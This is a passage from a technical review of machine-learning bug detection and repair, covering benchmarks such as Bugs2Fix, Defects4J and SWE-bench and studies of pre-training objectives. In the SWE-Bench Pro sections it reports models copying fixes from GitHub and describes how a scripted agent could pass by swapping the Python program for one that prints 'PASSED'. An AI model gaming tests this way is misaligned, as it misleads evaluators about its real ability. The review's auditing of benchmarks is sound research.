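Training on real fixes made the model worse at finding planted bugs. Richter and Wehrheim think it unlearned patterns that give away a planted bug but don't occur in real ones. They also tested whether the benefit comes from the mistakes themselves or just from the kind of function in which mistakes happen. They planted random bugs in the fixed versions of the same functions and used those for the second phase. Joint accuracy on real bugs rose only from 25.1 to 27.7, so the benefit comes mostly from the mistakes themselves.

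RealiT's most probable location and most probable repair, chosen separately, may leave the code unchanged. In `total_length`, for example, the location pointer could choose the `xs` in the third line while the repair pointer chooses the `xs` in the first, which would replace `xs` with itself. RealiT therefore searches for the most probable pair that changes the code. This raised joint accuracy from 36.7% to 39.0%, but it also raised the share of bug-free functions flagged as buggy from 23.0% to 29.5%.

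That last number is why RealiT would make a poor scanner despite its high joint accuracy. With 10 bugs in 1,000 functions, it would fix about four of them and raise about 290 false alarms. The detector from He and colleagues would find only one or two, with hardly any false alarms. Both phases of RealiT's training used as many buggy functions as clean ones, so the training data did not reflect how rare bugs are. RealiT suits a programmer who already knows that a function is wrong.

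Planting better bugs is an easier alternative to collecting real ones. *DeepMutants* (2021) trained on planted bugs chosen to fit the surrounding code and reports a gain of 5.82% on real bugs over training on weaker planted bugs. It also found that each detector did best on the type of planted bug it had trained on, so testing a detector on bugs planted the same way as its training bugs overstates its performance.

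### Language models and small bugs

A large language model needs no special training for the task, since a user can paste in a function and ask whether it has a bug. Most tests from 2025 and 2026 cover many kinds of small bugs, not just variable misuse, but the same two difficulties arise.

*One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) tested whether models could correctly judge both the buggy and the fixed version of the same code, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. Without further guidance, most models did no better than that. Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini tended to call everything buggy. When the question included a written rule describing the type of bug, Llama 4 judged 79.1% of the pairs correctly, with a precision of 92.2%. These models are now old, but the result suggests that part of the problem was the question, because "is there a bug?" doesn't specify how much evidence to require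 before calling code buggy.

Locating a bug is still harder than fixing it at a known place, as it was for the pointers. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) tested four models on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. Given only the source code, the best model named the faulty lines within ten attempts for 5.83% of the bugs. All four did better when they also received the bug report. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection in Python* (2026) tested two small open models, LLaMA 3.2 and Mistral, on real Python bugs. They identified 43.3% and 44.4% of the bugs, and in many other cases flagged a problem without identifying it. *Where's the Bug?* (2025) instead trains a small attention layer on a language model's internal vectors, using only the labels "buggy" and "not buggy". The attention weights then rank every line by how likely it is to contain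 the bug, even when the bug spans several lines.

Tests on planted bugs still overstate how well models find real ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five language models as reviewers of code changes and found that F1 dropped from 0.847 to 0.066 on real changes alone. Its planted bugs were short, of familiar types, and came one at a time.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by keeping the surrounding code the same. Twelve models reviewed 42 hardware designs, each in a correct version, a version with one operator changed, and a version with a bug that a language model had made while writing the design. The reviewers missed 9 of the 504 planted bugs and 28 of the 504 bugs made by the language model, about three times as many. Both numbers are small, whereas the 2020 models missed more than half of the real bugs in their test. The reviewers also rejected about 22%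 of the correct designs, not much better than the 29.8% of clean functions that GREAT flagged.

If 10 of 1,000 designs had a bug, a reviewer with these rates would catch more than nine of them and reject about 218 correct designs, so about 4% of the designs it rejected would have a bug. If 300 of the 1,000 had a bug, that share would be about 65%.

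## Evidence on generating bug fixes

A model with two pointers can only repair a bug by copying a variable from one place in the function to another. Most bugs need a different fix, such as adding a check, changing a function call or deleting a line. For these, researchers train a model that takes the buggy function as input and writes out the whole corrected function. On the buggy `total_length`, the pointers give two positions, 19 and 6, while a generating model has to write all 24 tokens, 23 of which are copies of its input. The generating model can make any change, but it can also break code that was correct.

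### Bugs2Fix

Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2018) introduced Bugs2Fix, the usual dataset for this task, in *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*. They searched GitHub's public record from 2011 to 2017 for commits whose messages contained "fix" or "solve" together with "bug", "issue", "problem" or "error". They found about 10 million, and two of the researchers read a sample of 384 and judged 97.6% to be real bug fixes. After they dropped commits that had no Java code or touched more than five Java files, 787,178 remained, containing about 2.3 million pairs of a method before and after a fix. The final dataset has 58,350 pairs of small methods (up to 50 tokens) and 65,455 pairs of medium methods (51 to 100 tokens), with a tenth of each set used for testing.

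To keep the vocabulary small, Tufano and colleagues replaced names and constants with numbered placeholders. They made an exception for 272 very common words, which they call idioms, such as `size`, `min` and 0. Their example is a method that should return the smallest number in a list. In simplified form:

```
buggy                  if (myList.size() >= 0) return getFirst(myList); return 0;
fixed                  if (myList.size() >= 1) return min(myList); return null;
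fixed, placeholders    if (VAR_1.METHOD_2() >= INT_2) return METHOD_4(VAR_1); return null;
fixed, with idioms     if (VAR_1.size() >= 1) return min(VAR_1); return null;
```

The third line contains `INT_2` and `METHOD_4`, which don't occur in the buggy method, so they couldn't be translated back into real code. The idioms solve this problem here, and the researchers discarded pairs where they don't. Every fix in Bugs2Fix therefore uses only words from the buggy method and the list of idioms, which excludes any repair that introduces one of the project's own functions that the buggy method doesn't already use.

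Tufano and colleagues used exact match as their measure. They trained a recurrent network and let it produce up to 50 candidates per method. They also tested it, without further training, on CodRep, a collection of real commits from seven earlier studies. These are the percentages of methods for which one of the candidates was an exact match:

| Candidates | Small | Medium | CodRep, small | CodRep, medium |
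|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.22 | 3.22 | 2.14 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 27.33 | 13.12 | 10.27 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 36.31 | 17.82 | 14.86 | 5.81 |
| 50 | 50.16 | 28.55 | 26.66 | 12.07 |

The paper describes the CodRep results as slightly lower, but with a single attempt they are less than a quarter of the others. The 50% in the last row is useful only to someone who can find the right candidate among 50, for example with a good set of tests.

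### Why copying the bug scores well

Some papers on this data also report BLEU. It takes the share of single tokens in the output that also occur in the reference, then the same share for runs of two, three and four tokens, and combines the four by multiplying them and taking the fourth root. Suppose a model returns the buggy `total_length` unchanged. One token out of 24 is wrong, and it spoils a few of the longer runs:

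```
BLEU = (23/24 × 21/23 × 19/22 × 17/21)^(1/4) = 0.88
```

Leaving the buggy code unchanged scores 88 out of 100. A correct rewrite with the single line `return len(xs) + len(ys)` would score lower because it shares less text with the reference.

The same thing happens on the real data. *GraphCodeBERT* (2020) includes a baseline that copies the buggy method:

| Method | Exact match, small | Exact match, medium | BLEU, small | BLEU, medium |
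|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 0 | 0 | 78.06 | 90.91 |
| Recurrent network | 10.0 | 2.5 | 76.76 | 72.08 |
| Transformer | 14.7 | 3.7 | 77.21 | 89.25 |

The Transformer repairs about one in seven small methods, but its BLEU score is lower than that of copying the buggy code unchanged, which repairs none. *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (2023) also found, on different data, that a trained model had a lower BLEU score (88.67) than copying (90.80).

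### What the placeholders cost

Replacing names with placeholders helped a small network but hurt a larger one. Drain, Svyatkovskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Bug-Fixes Using Pretrained Transformers*, trained models on Bugs2Fix with the real names restored. Exact match on small methods fell from 17.0% to 9.2% for a recurrent network with 250,000 parameters. For a Transformer with 60 million parameters, it rose from 11.1% to 14.6% on small methods and from 2.7% to 3.7% on medium ones. This Transformer splits names into subtokens, so it doesn't need placeholders. The gain from real names may be smaller than these results suggest, because the plain Transformer in the *GraphCodeBERT* table, using the standard data with placeholders, scored about as well as this one did with real names.

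Many of the Transformer's repairs only deleted code. This was true of 557 of the 648 small methods it repaired with placeholders for names, and 505 of the 854 it repaired with real names. Real names raised the share of all methods repaired by adding or changing code from 1.6% to 6.0%, so their benefit is much clearer here than in the total number of repairs.

Drain and colleagues also looked at the fixes their models missed and concluded that many were impossible to find from the method alone. For example, one method takes the top item off a stack and moves an index down by one, but whether the index should stop at 0 or at −1 depends on code elsewhere in the class. They guessed that the best scores at the time, 17.7% on small methods and 8.0% on medium ones, were near the practical limit. Pre-trained models have since passed that. *Fix Bugs with Transformer through a Neural-Symbolic Edit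 Grammar* (2022) reports 24.04% for a model that predicts edits instead of rewriting the method.

In *A Controlled Experiment of Different Code Representations for Learning-Based Program Repair*, Namavar, Nashid and Mesbah (2021) trained 21 models on planted JavaScript bugs, such as swapped arguments, and changed one factor at a time. The more abstract formats replace some names with placeholders, so `setTimeout(delay, fn)` becomes something like `setTimeout(number, function)`. Abstraction raised accuracy but made the suggestions less useful to the developers who judged them. No single format was best for every kind of bug, and some models did better with one format for the buggy code and another for the fix.

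### Valid syntax, no repairs

Samant (2025), in *Syntax Is Not Enough*, tested whether grammatical output indicates that a model can fix bugs. The model was the smallest released version of CodeT5, a pre-trained Transformer, with 60.5 million parameters. Samant trained it for 11 hours on a laptop's graphics chip, using the 52,364 training pairs in the medium subset of Bugs2Fix. After training, a parser accepted 94% of its outputs as valid Java, but none matched the developer's fix.

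Samant read ten test cases by hand and sorted them into two types:

- In eight, the model returned the buggy method unchanged. One of these called a method on `VAR_1` where the fix used `VAR_2`.
- In two, it changed the structure of the code. Once it removed a faulty `if` block, as the developer had, but differed from the fix elsewhere. Once it removed a `try` block and broke the method.

This explains the 94%, since the buggy methods are real Java and a model that copies them produces syntactically correct code without having learned anything about bugs.

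The result for repairs is much weaker evidence because the test used only ten cases. A model that fixes 3.7% of medium methods, like the plain Transformer in the *GraphCodeBERT* table, would get none of ten right about 69% of the time. Samant also reports zero exact matches in the checks during training. If those checks used the same 100 examples as the syntax check, about four matches would be expected, so this model may have been worse than others of its size. The scoring may also explain the lack of matches, because it compares characters and counts a single extra space as a failure. Samant says that *GraphCodeBERT* achieved 30% on this kind of task, but the table in the *GraphCodeBERT* paper gives 17.3% for small methods and 9.1% for medium ones.

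Samant blames the placeholders, the training objective and the size of the model. The placeholders are a doubtful cause when the bug is a wrong variable, since Chirkova and Troshin's models found misused variables as well with placeholders as with names. The training objective is a more convincing cause. Suppose a method has five suspicious places and the model gives each a 20% chance of being the bug. At the first one, leaving the code alone is 80% likely to be right. A perfect model that had changed nothing by the last place would make a change there, because every pair in Bugs2Fix differs somewhere. A weaker model treats each place separately and copies all five.

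### Defects4J and patches that pass the tests

Evaluators can also run the repaired program instead of checking for an exact match. Defects4J, first released in 2014, collects real bugs from well-known Java projects, each with the developer's fix and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. Version 1.5 has 438 bugs. A repair system proposes patches, and the evaluator applies each one and runs the tests.

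A patch that passes all the tests is called plausible. It is correct only if the patched program also does what it should on other inputs, and a person usually has to judge this. Suppose the only test of `total_length` uses a list of two items and a list of one, and expects 3. A patch that replaces the third line with `m = 1` passes this test but is not correct.

Generated fixes often pass the tests without correctly repairing the bug. Drain and colleagues recount that GenProg, an early repair system without a neural network, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs. A later check found that 53 of the 55 fixes only satisfied the tests, and that most of those 53 just deleted code. A fix can also pass the tests while rewriting far more code than necessary. In the 2023 CodeT5 study, a baseline that ignored the buggy program and returned a different correct one from the training data passed every test,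 but it changed more than three times as much code as the real corrections.

### Had the models seen the fixes?

Projects in Defects4J have been public for many years, so a language model may have trained on the fixed files. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, looked for signs of this in open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the fixed files of five benchmarks with files from GitHub repositories created in 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen. They took three measurements:

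1. Membership is the share of a benchmark's projects that appear in The Stack, a large public collection of code for training models.
2. Negative log-likelihood measures how surprising a file is to the model. It is the average of −log(p) over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower means more familiar.
3. For 5-gram accuracy, the model receives the first part of a file and continues it. The score is the share of attempts in which the next five tokens match exactly.

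The Stack contained 80% of the projects in Defects4J and 83% to 92% of those in SWE-bench Lite, a set of Python tasks. It contained only 39% to 61% of the projects in GitBug-Java, which other researchers had recently built to avoid such overlap.

CodeGen-Multi, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2022, showed the clearest signs of having memorized Defects4J. Its negative log-likelihood on Defects4J was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for each correct token. On new Java code, the negative log-likelihood was 5.63 times as high, or about 43% per token. Its 5-gram accuracy on Defects4J was 82%, 34 percentage points higher than on new code. Given the first eleven lines of one excerpt, it wrote the rest of the developer's solution word for word, including the comments.

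Llama 3.1 (2024) showed little sign of memorization. For its 70-billion-parameter version, GitBug-Java was only 1.27 times as surprising as Defects4J. But these measurements can miss memorized fixes. In one case, Llama put a line break inside an otherwise correct phrase, so the 5-gram didn't count as a match. Most of a fixed file is also unchanged code, so an average over the file mostly reflects that code rather than the few lines the fix changed.

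Later studies have used two arguments against memorization. *ASAD* (2026), a system of debugging agents, fixed at most 32.5% of bugs, and the paper argues that models which had memorized Defects4J would have come close to 100%. That argument rules out only complete memorization, since a model that remembered a tenth of the fixes would still have an inflated score. *CausalRepair* (2026) used Defects4J-Trans, a version of Defects4J in which other researchers had rewritten the code without changing its behaviour. The system repaired 289 bugs, while its language model, DeepSeek-V3, repaired 97 on its own. Memorization can't easily explain a threefold difference between two systems with the same model. It could still have raised both scores, because a model that has learned a fix may apply the same idea to rewritten code.

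### Fixing issues in whole repositories

SWE-bench (2023) tests fixes in whole projects instead of single methods. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each starts from an issue, a problem report that users or developers wrote on GitHub. The system receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and returns a code change that can span any number of files. The change counts only if it passes every test in two hidden groups. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second group pass both before and after a correct fix, and check that the change hasn't broken existing features.

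Some SWE-bench issues were too vague to solve, and some tests were too narrow. For SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. This was the standard test for coding agents for a year and a half, and the best score rose to 80.9%. OpenAI then abandoned it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them were faulty. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, correct fixes failed because the tests required details that the issue never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, `get_annotation`, which the tests import. In 18.8%, correct fixes failed because the tests checked for extra features.

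The audit also found clear evidence of memorization in newer and larger models than Ramos and colleagues tested. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the developer's fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from the task's ID number alone. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. Direct questions like these can reveal a memorized fix that an average over whole files would hide.

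Other audits looked at the passes instead of the failures:

- *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a check of 251 patches by one early agent, where the issue text already contained the full solution in 32.67% of cases. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), removing those cases and the passes that relied on weak tests lowered the agent's score on SWE-bench from 12.47% to 3.97%.
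- *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents. They rejected 19.78%. In one task, the original tests tried only text passwords, so 25 patches passed that fail on any other kind.
- *TestJack* (2026) refuted 7.6% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on its successor, SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Marathon, a newer benchmark, the share was 53.6%.

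The rates of 19.78% and 7.6% were measured on the same benchmark, but for different agents and with different ways of checking. Faulty tests both raise and lower scores, and you can't tell from a single score which effect is larger.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the scores of late 2026

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and its solutions often span several files. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, had already removed the benchmark from its rankings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*,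 the company had found models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

In October 2026, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI published *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that automatic audits had flagged. For each repaired instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original wrote a solution from the text alone, and the repair was kept only if that solution passed. The most common defects were faults in the grading software (247 tasks) and requirements missing from the instructions (141). In one task, the tests expected an app to appear as `Sample`, but the instructions led agents to report `Sample.app`. After the instructions were changed to mention the ending, all five systems that tried the task again solved it.

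The team also closed off ways to pass without solving the task. One leading model had copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of these still passed with GitHub blocked. The original set-up ran the tests on the same computer the agent had used, so a scripted agent could pass by replacing the Python program with one that prints `PASSED`. The new version cuts off the network, removes the fix from the project's history and applies each patch to a fresh copy before testing.

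These are percentages of tasks solved, on all 642 tasks and on a Hard subset of 51 that at least two of five model families had failed:

| System | All tasks | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9 | 58.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2 | 52.9 |

Most of the strongest systems' earlier failures were therefore caused by faults in the benchmark. But as Dan and colleagues acknowledge, the fixes were public before these models were trained, and cutting off network access can't remove what a model learned in training.

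New tasks give lower scores. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had working engineers write 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects. The median request has 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Pigott chose the tasks because current models found them hard, so these scores don't measure the share of ordinary work that agents can do. Testing on private code avoids memorization altogether. On Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which uses code licensed from companies, the top system solved 38.8%, but the benchmark has only ten tasks.

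Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every ranking come with a record of its audits, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* meets much of this standard, though it can't be used to check what the models memorized.

### From isolated functions to agents

The plain Transformer's 3.7% and Claude Opus 5's 99.4% come from different tasks. The Transformer had to reproduce the text of the developer's fix from a method with no names and no description of the fault. An agent has a report of what went wrong, can open the other files and needs only a change that passes the tests. For the stack in Drain and colleagues' example, it could look up whether the index starts at 0 or −1. The Bugs2Fix scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a modern agent repairs code, and they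 were never a limit on what Transformers can do.

The measurement problems of older bug-fixing benchmarks carry over to newer ones. A model could get a good BLEU score by leaving the bug in place, GenProg could pass the tests by deleting code, and agents passed SWE-bench Verified with patches that fail stronger tests. Models may also have memorized fixes in both old and new benchmarks, because both draw on public projects.

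Small models and agents fail in different ways. Samant's model mostly copied its input. In the runs that Dan and colleagues analyzed, the median failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful one, so the agents kept working on a wrong solution. The odds of success were roughly twice as high when the agent ran the tests after its last edit, comparing runs of similar length in the same programming language and with the same software controlling the agent's tools. This may be partly because tests are easier to run on easier tasks. The choice of software mattered less, changing the score by less than two points for two of three open models and by 7.5 for the third, Inkling.

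## Pre-training, scale and the value of structure

Most code models since 2020 start with pre-training on millions of programs. The training task, or objective, needs no human labels because the answers come from the code itself. Even if the finished model receives only plain text, developers can use structure at this stage by training the network to predict parts of the syntax tree or the data flow. They hope this also helps it with ordinary code.

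### The main objectives

The table gives one training example for each objective, using the corrected `total_length`, whose third line is `m = len(ys)`:

| Objective | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | The function, with `m = ___(ys)` | `len` |
| Next token | Everything up to `m = len(` | `ys` |
| Span denoising | The function, with `m = ___` | `len(ys)` |
| Identifier masking | The function, with `___ = len(___)` | `m` and `ys` |
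| Data-flow prediction | The code and its variables, with some links between them hidden | The `n` in the last line gets its value from the `n` in the second line |
| Tree prediction | The syntax tree, perhaps with some nodes out of order | Whether the order has changed |

Masked-token prediction suits encoders, next-token prediction suits decoders, and span denoising suits encoder-decoder models. PLBART's decoder generates the whole function instead of only the missing piece, which slows training.

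Many models combine several objectives. CodeBERT, an encoder from 2020, also learns to spot tokens that a small second network has swapped in, a task similar to finding a misused variable. GraphCodeBERT predicts hidden links in a data-flow graph and matches each variable in the graph to its place in the code. CodeT5 restores hidden spans and identifiers and also translates between functions and their English descriptions. TreeBERT receives a syntax tree with some names hidden and generates the complete code.

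### Fifteen models retrained on the same data

We can't tell from published scores which pre-training objective works best, because the models also differ in size and training data. PLBART, for example, learned from 230 million functions and CodeT5 from 8.35 million. In *Comparing the Pretrained Models of Source Code by Re-pretraining*, Niu, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained 15 models from 2020 to 2022 again, using the same procedure for each. They used layers of the same size, six in each encoder or decoder, and 6.4 million functions in six languages from CodeSearchNet. They then adapted each model to ten tasks, with three runs per task.

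The table shows nine of the 15 models. The completion column measures the percentage of next tokens predicted correctly on Python150k, and the bug-fix columns measure exact matches on Bugs2Fix. The code search column measures the MRR for finding the right function from an English query.

| Model | Design | Objectives | Completion | Small fixes | Medium fixes | Code search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
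| C-BERT | Encoder | Masked tokens | 72.30 | 15.44 | 4.98 | 26.17 |
| CodeBERT | Encoder | Masked and swapped tokens | 72.12 | 16.42 | 5.61 | 26.96 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Encoder | Masked tokens, data flow | 72.64 | 16.70 | 7.92 | 33.38 |
| CodeGPT-adapted | Decoder | Next token | 75.42 | 17.82 | 7.50 | 31.71 |
| T5-learning | Both | Spans | 73.45 | 16.58 | 7.30 | 30.35 |
| DeepDebug | Both | Spans | 73.13 | 18.06 | 9.80 | 30.72 |
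| CoTexT | Both | Spans | 72.87 | 20.15 | 9.33 | 32.68 |
| CodeT5 | Both | Spans, identifiers, descriptions | 73.39 | 20.36 | 9.83 | 33.10 |
| TreeBERT | Both | Tree | 72.50 | 20.00 | 9.28 | 32.36 |

The model pre-trained on next-token prediction scored highest on code completion, as one would expect when the pre-training task and the test are nearly the same. The models with the next two highest scores, 74.61 and 74.23, were also trained to predict upcoming tokens.

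Data flow seems to help most with code search, where GraphCodeBERT beats CodeBERT by 6.4 points. The two models also differ in that only CodeBERT trains on swapped tokens. But swapped tokens made little difference in the comparison between CodeBERT and C-BERT, so most of the gain probably comes from data flow.

The case for trees in bug fixing is weaker. TreeBERT fixes 20.00% of small methods, but CoTexT and CodeT5 do slightly better without a tree. CoTexT, DeepDebug and T5-learning share a design and an objective, yet their scores on small methods range from 16.58% to 20.15%. They differ mainly in how they use the functions' documentation. CoTexT joins it to the code, T5-learning processes it separately, and DeepDebug leaves it out. Gaps of two or three points between models with different objectives are therefore hard to interpret.

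Niu and colleagues conclude that structure-aware objectives can help on seven of the ten tasks, all except completion, translation and generating code from a description. This broadly agrees with the 2021 finding that the value of syntax depends on the task. But their method favours this result. For each task, they listed the objectives that occurred most often among the five best models. Only three of the 15 models train on structure, and two have both an encoder and a decoder, which makes them about twice as large as the encoder-only and decoder-only models. For code summarization, they list structure as helpful in their summary table but report no significant contribution in their discussion.

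Longer training could also change the ranking, since the retrained models all trained for 500,000 steps. This took about eight days on four GPUs for CodeGPT-adapted and nearly 19 for the slowest model. CodeT5 apparently was not retrained, because the researchers exclude it when describing which models they retrained. If they used the released version, it had learned from about 30% more functions, including some in C#, which the shared data lacks.

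T5-learning, an early use of the T5 design for code, shows how much the set-up can matter. In its original paper, it fixed about 10% of small methods and 3% of medium ones. When Niu and colleagues retrained it, it fixed 16.58% and 7.30%. They credit the larger training collection, since the original model had learned only from the Java part, about a quarter of the functions. If they are right, functions in other languages helped the model fix Java. The two teams also tuned the model separately, which may explain part of the gain.

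### Writing the tree out as text

A model that accepts only sequences can still work with a tree if a program writes the tree out with brackets. Agarwal, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Structured Code Representations Enable Data-Efficient Adaptation of Code Language Models*, did this with models already pre-trained on plain code. They marked the start and end of every node, so that `len(ys)` became something like `(call len (arguments ( ys ) arguments) call)`. They gave each marker its own token and continued pre-training for one pass over 8.5 million functions.

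During this extra training, CodeT5 had to restore whole missing subtrees, or all the node types at once. The table shows what each step added when the researchers adapted the model with 500 examples per task. The first two columns use CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also compares syntax trees and data flow, and the last uses BLEU:

| CodeT5 with 500 examples | Java to C# | Python from descriptions | Summaries of Go functions |
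|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 76.24 | 18.86 | 17.51 |
| Trees | 65.04 | 3.94 | 16.03 |
| Trees, one token per marker | 77.83 | 25.99 | 16.69 |
| The same, after further pre-training on trees | 81.91 | 30.58 | 24.49 |

Without separate tokens for the markers, the trees made results worse, because the tokenizer cut the markers into meaningless pieces. Most of the gain in translation and summarization came from the further pre-training. The comparison doesn't include a CodeT5 model given the same extra training on plain text, so some of this gain may come from the additional data rather than the trees.

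The benefit was largest when there were few examples to learn from, and it didn't consistently shrink as the model grew. With 100 examples, the gain on Java to C# translation was 6.2 points for a model with 60 million parameters, 6.1 for 220 million and 5.0 for 770 million. On Go summaries, it rose from 2.9 to 9.5 points over the same range. However, even 770 million parameters is small for a language model.

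### Grammar rules in larger models

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Based Code Representation*, tested whether a grammar helps large models even though they rarely make syntax errors. They used GrammarCoder, a pair of models with 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters.

GrammarCoder writes a program as a series of grammar rules, each of which states how to build one construct from smaller parts. It goes through the syntax tree in depth-first order, gives each rule a single token, and writes names and constants as ordinary subtokens. In simplified form, `m = len(ys)` becomes:

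```
[assignment → name = expression]   m
[expression → call]   [call → name arguments]   len
[arguments → ( name )]   ys
```

The equals sign and the brackets need no tokens, because the rules already contain them. The rules added about 1,200 entries to the vocabulary. When generating code, the model predicts a call before it predicts `len`, much as tree-based completion models predict a node's type before its value. Ordinary software then converts the finished sequence of rules back into Python.

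The researchers started from two existing models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5, and continued pre-training on about 10 billion tokens of Python. They trained another copy of each on the same data as plain text. The models then wrote functions from English descriptions, with one attempt each. The table gives the percentage that passed the tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises:

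| Starting model | Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | No further training | 34.8 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | Plain text | 43.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | Grammar rules | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | No further training | 37.2 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Plain text | 50.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Grammar rules | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The smaller model solved 32 more of HumanEval's 164 problems with grammar rules than with plain text, and the larger model solved 21 more. Fixing syntax errors can't explain these gains, because the plain-text models made fewer than three such errors on the two benchmarks.

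Liang and colleagues suggest that grammar rules make small but important differences easier to distinguish. The expressions `a * b + c` and `a * (b + c)` differ by two brackets, but they have different trees, because the addition is at the top of the first and under the multiplication in the second. In a similar pair from the paper, the plain text differs by two tokens and the grammar version by six. Turning a wrong program into its corrected version took an average of 14.33 token changes in plain text and 27.43 with grammar rules.

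This explanation is not well supported. An overlapping team later measured the grammar version of Python at 1.7 to 2 times the length of plain text. If everything is nearly twice as long, the differences will tend to be nearly twice as long too.

The researchers also trained the models to classify programs as correct or wrong. GrammarCoder's F1 was 79.3, compared with 67.1 for the DeepSeek-Coder model it started from. But that DeepSeek-Coder model had not received the extra 10 billion tokens, so the classification test can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the additional data.

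The main result also has limits:

- The experiment covers only Python and only writing functions from descriptions. It doesn't test completion, naming or bug fixing.
- The models had learned from plain text before they ever received grammar rules. The experiment can't show whether grammar rules would help a model that used them from the beginning.
- The researchers acknowledge that the format has trouble with unfinished code, which a parser may reject.

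A plain-text model can also make up for its format with more data. After training on examples of instructions and answers, the larger GrammarCoder scored 73.2 on HumanEval. OpenCoder, a plain-text model of the same size trained on more than 900 billion tokens, scored 72.5. The comparison favors GrammarCoder, whose own pre-training used about a hundredth as much data, although it started from a model that had already learned from much more.

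### Smaller gains and a simpler format

Several of the same researchers ran a second test, which found smaller gains. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GramTrans*, trained three models on about 4 million instruction examples, writing the same Python answers in five formats. The scores are averages over HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both:

| Format | StarCoder, 1B | DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Length compared with plain Python |
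|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 62.2 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 100% |
| SimPy, a shortened Python | 63.3 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 91–93% |
| Grammar rules | 65.4 | 67.4 | 65.7 | 172–205% |
| Partly rearranged Python | 65.8 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 104–105% |
| Fully rearranged Python | 66.4 | 68.3 | 67.2 | 120–122% |

Grammar rules still beat plain Python in all three models, but by only two to three points, and the grammar-rule representation was up to twice as long. On HumanEval alone, the gain was three to four points, compared with 13 and 20 in the GrammarCoder experiment. Instruction training probably closed most of the gap. It raised the smaller GrammarCoder model from 63.4 to 70.7, while plain-text models, which started much lower, had more room to improve. Liang and colleagues did not instruction-train their plain-text versions, so their results can't confirm this.

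The rearranged formats come from a different idea about why grammar rules help. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a model does better on code that is easier to parse. In ordinary Python, a parser that has received only `n` can't determine whether it is a complete expression or the start of `n + m`. If the plus sign comes first, as in `+ n m`, the first token identifies the expression as an addition. A grammar is LL(1) if a parser can always choose the right rule by looking one token ahead.

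The GramTrans software converts a grammar to this form automatically. Where rules can begin with the same symbol, it puts a new marker in front of one of them or moves an existing symbol to the front. For example, `len(ys)` becomes `[call] len(ys)`. The partly rearranged version, which removes only the most obvious conflicts, does as well as the full version and makes the code about 5% longer.

The researchers first tested the conjecture on a small language for arithmetic problems. They wrote its programs in four forms and trained Qwen2.5 on each. The easiest form to parse scored 82.00 and the others scored 81.74, 81.14 and 80.41, in the predicted order. But the range is only 1.6 points, or about 30 of 1,883 problems. The significance tests compare five checkpoints of the model saved during one training run, so they don't capture how much scores would vary between runs. In the larger experiment,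 the researchers also picked the five checkpoints with the best benchmark scores, which makes every format look somewhat better than it is.

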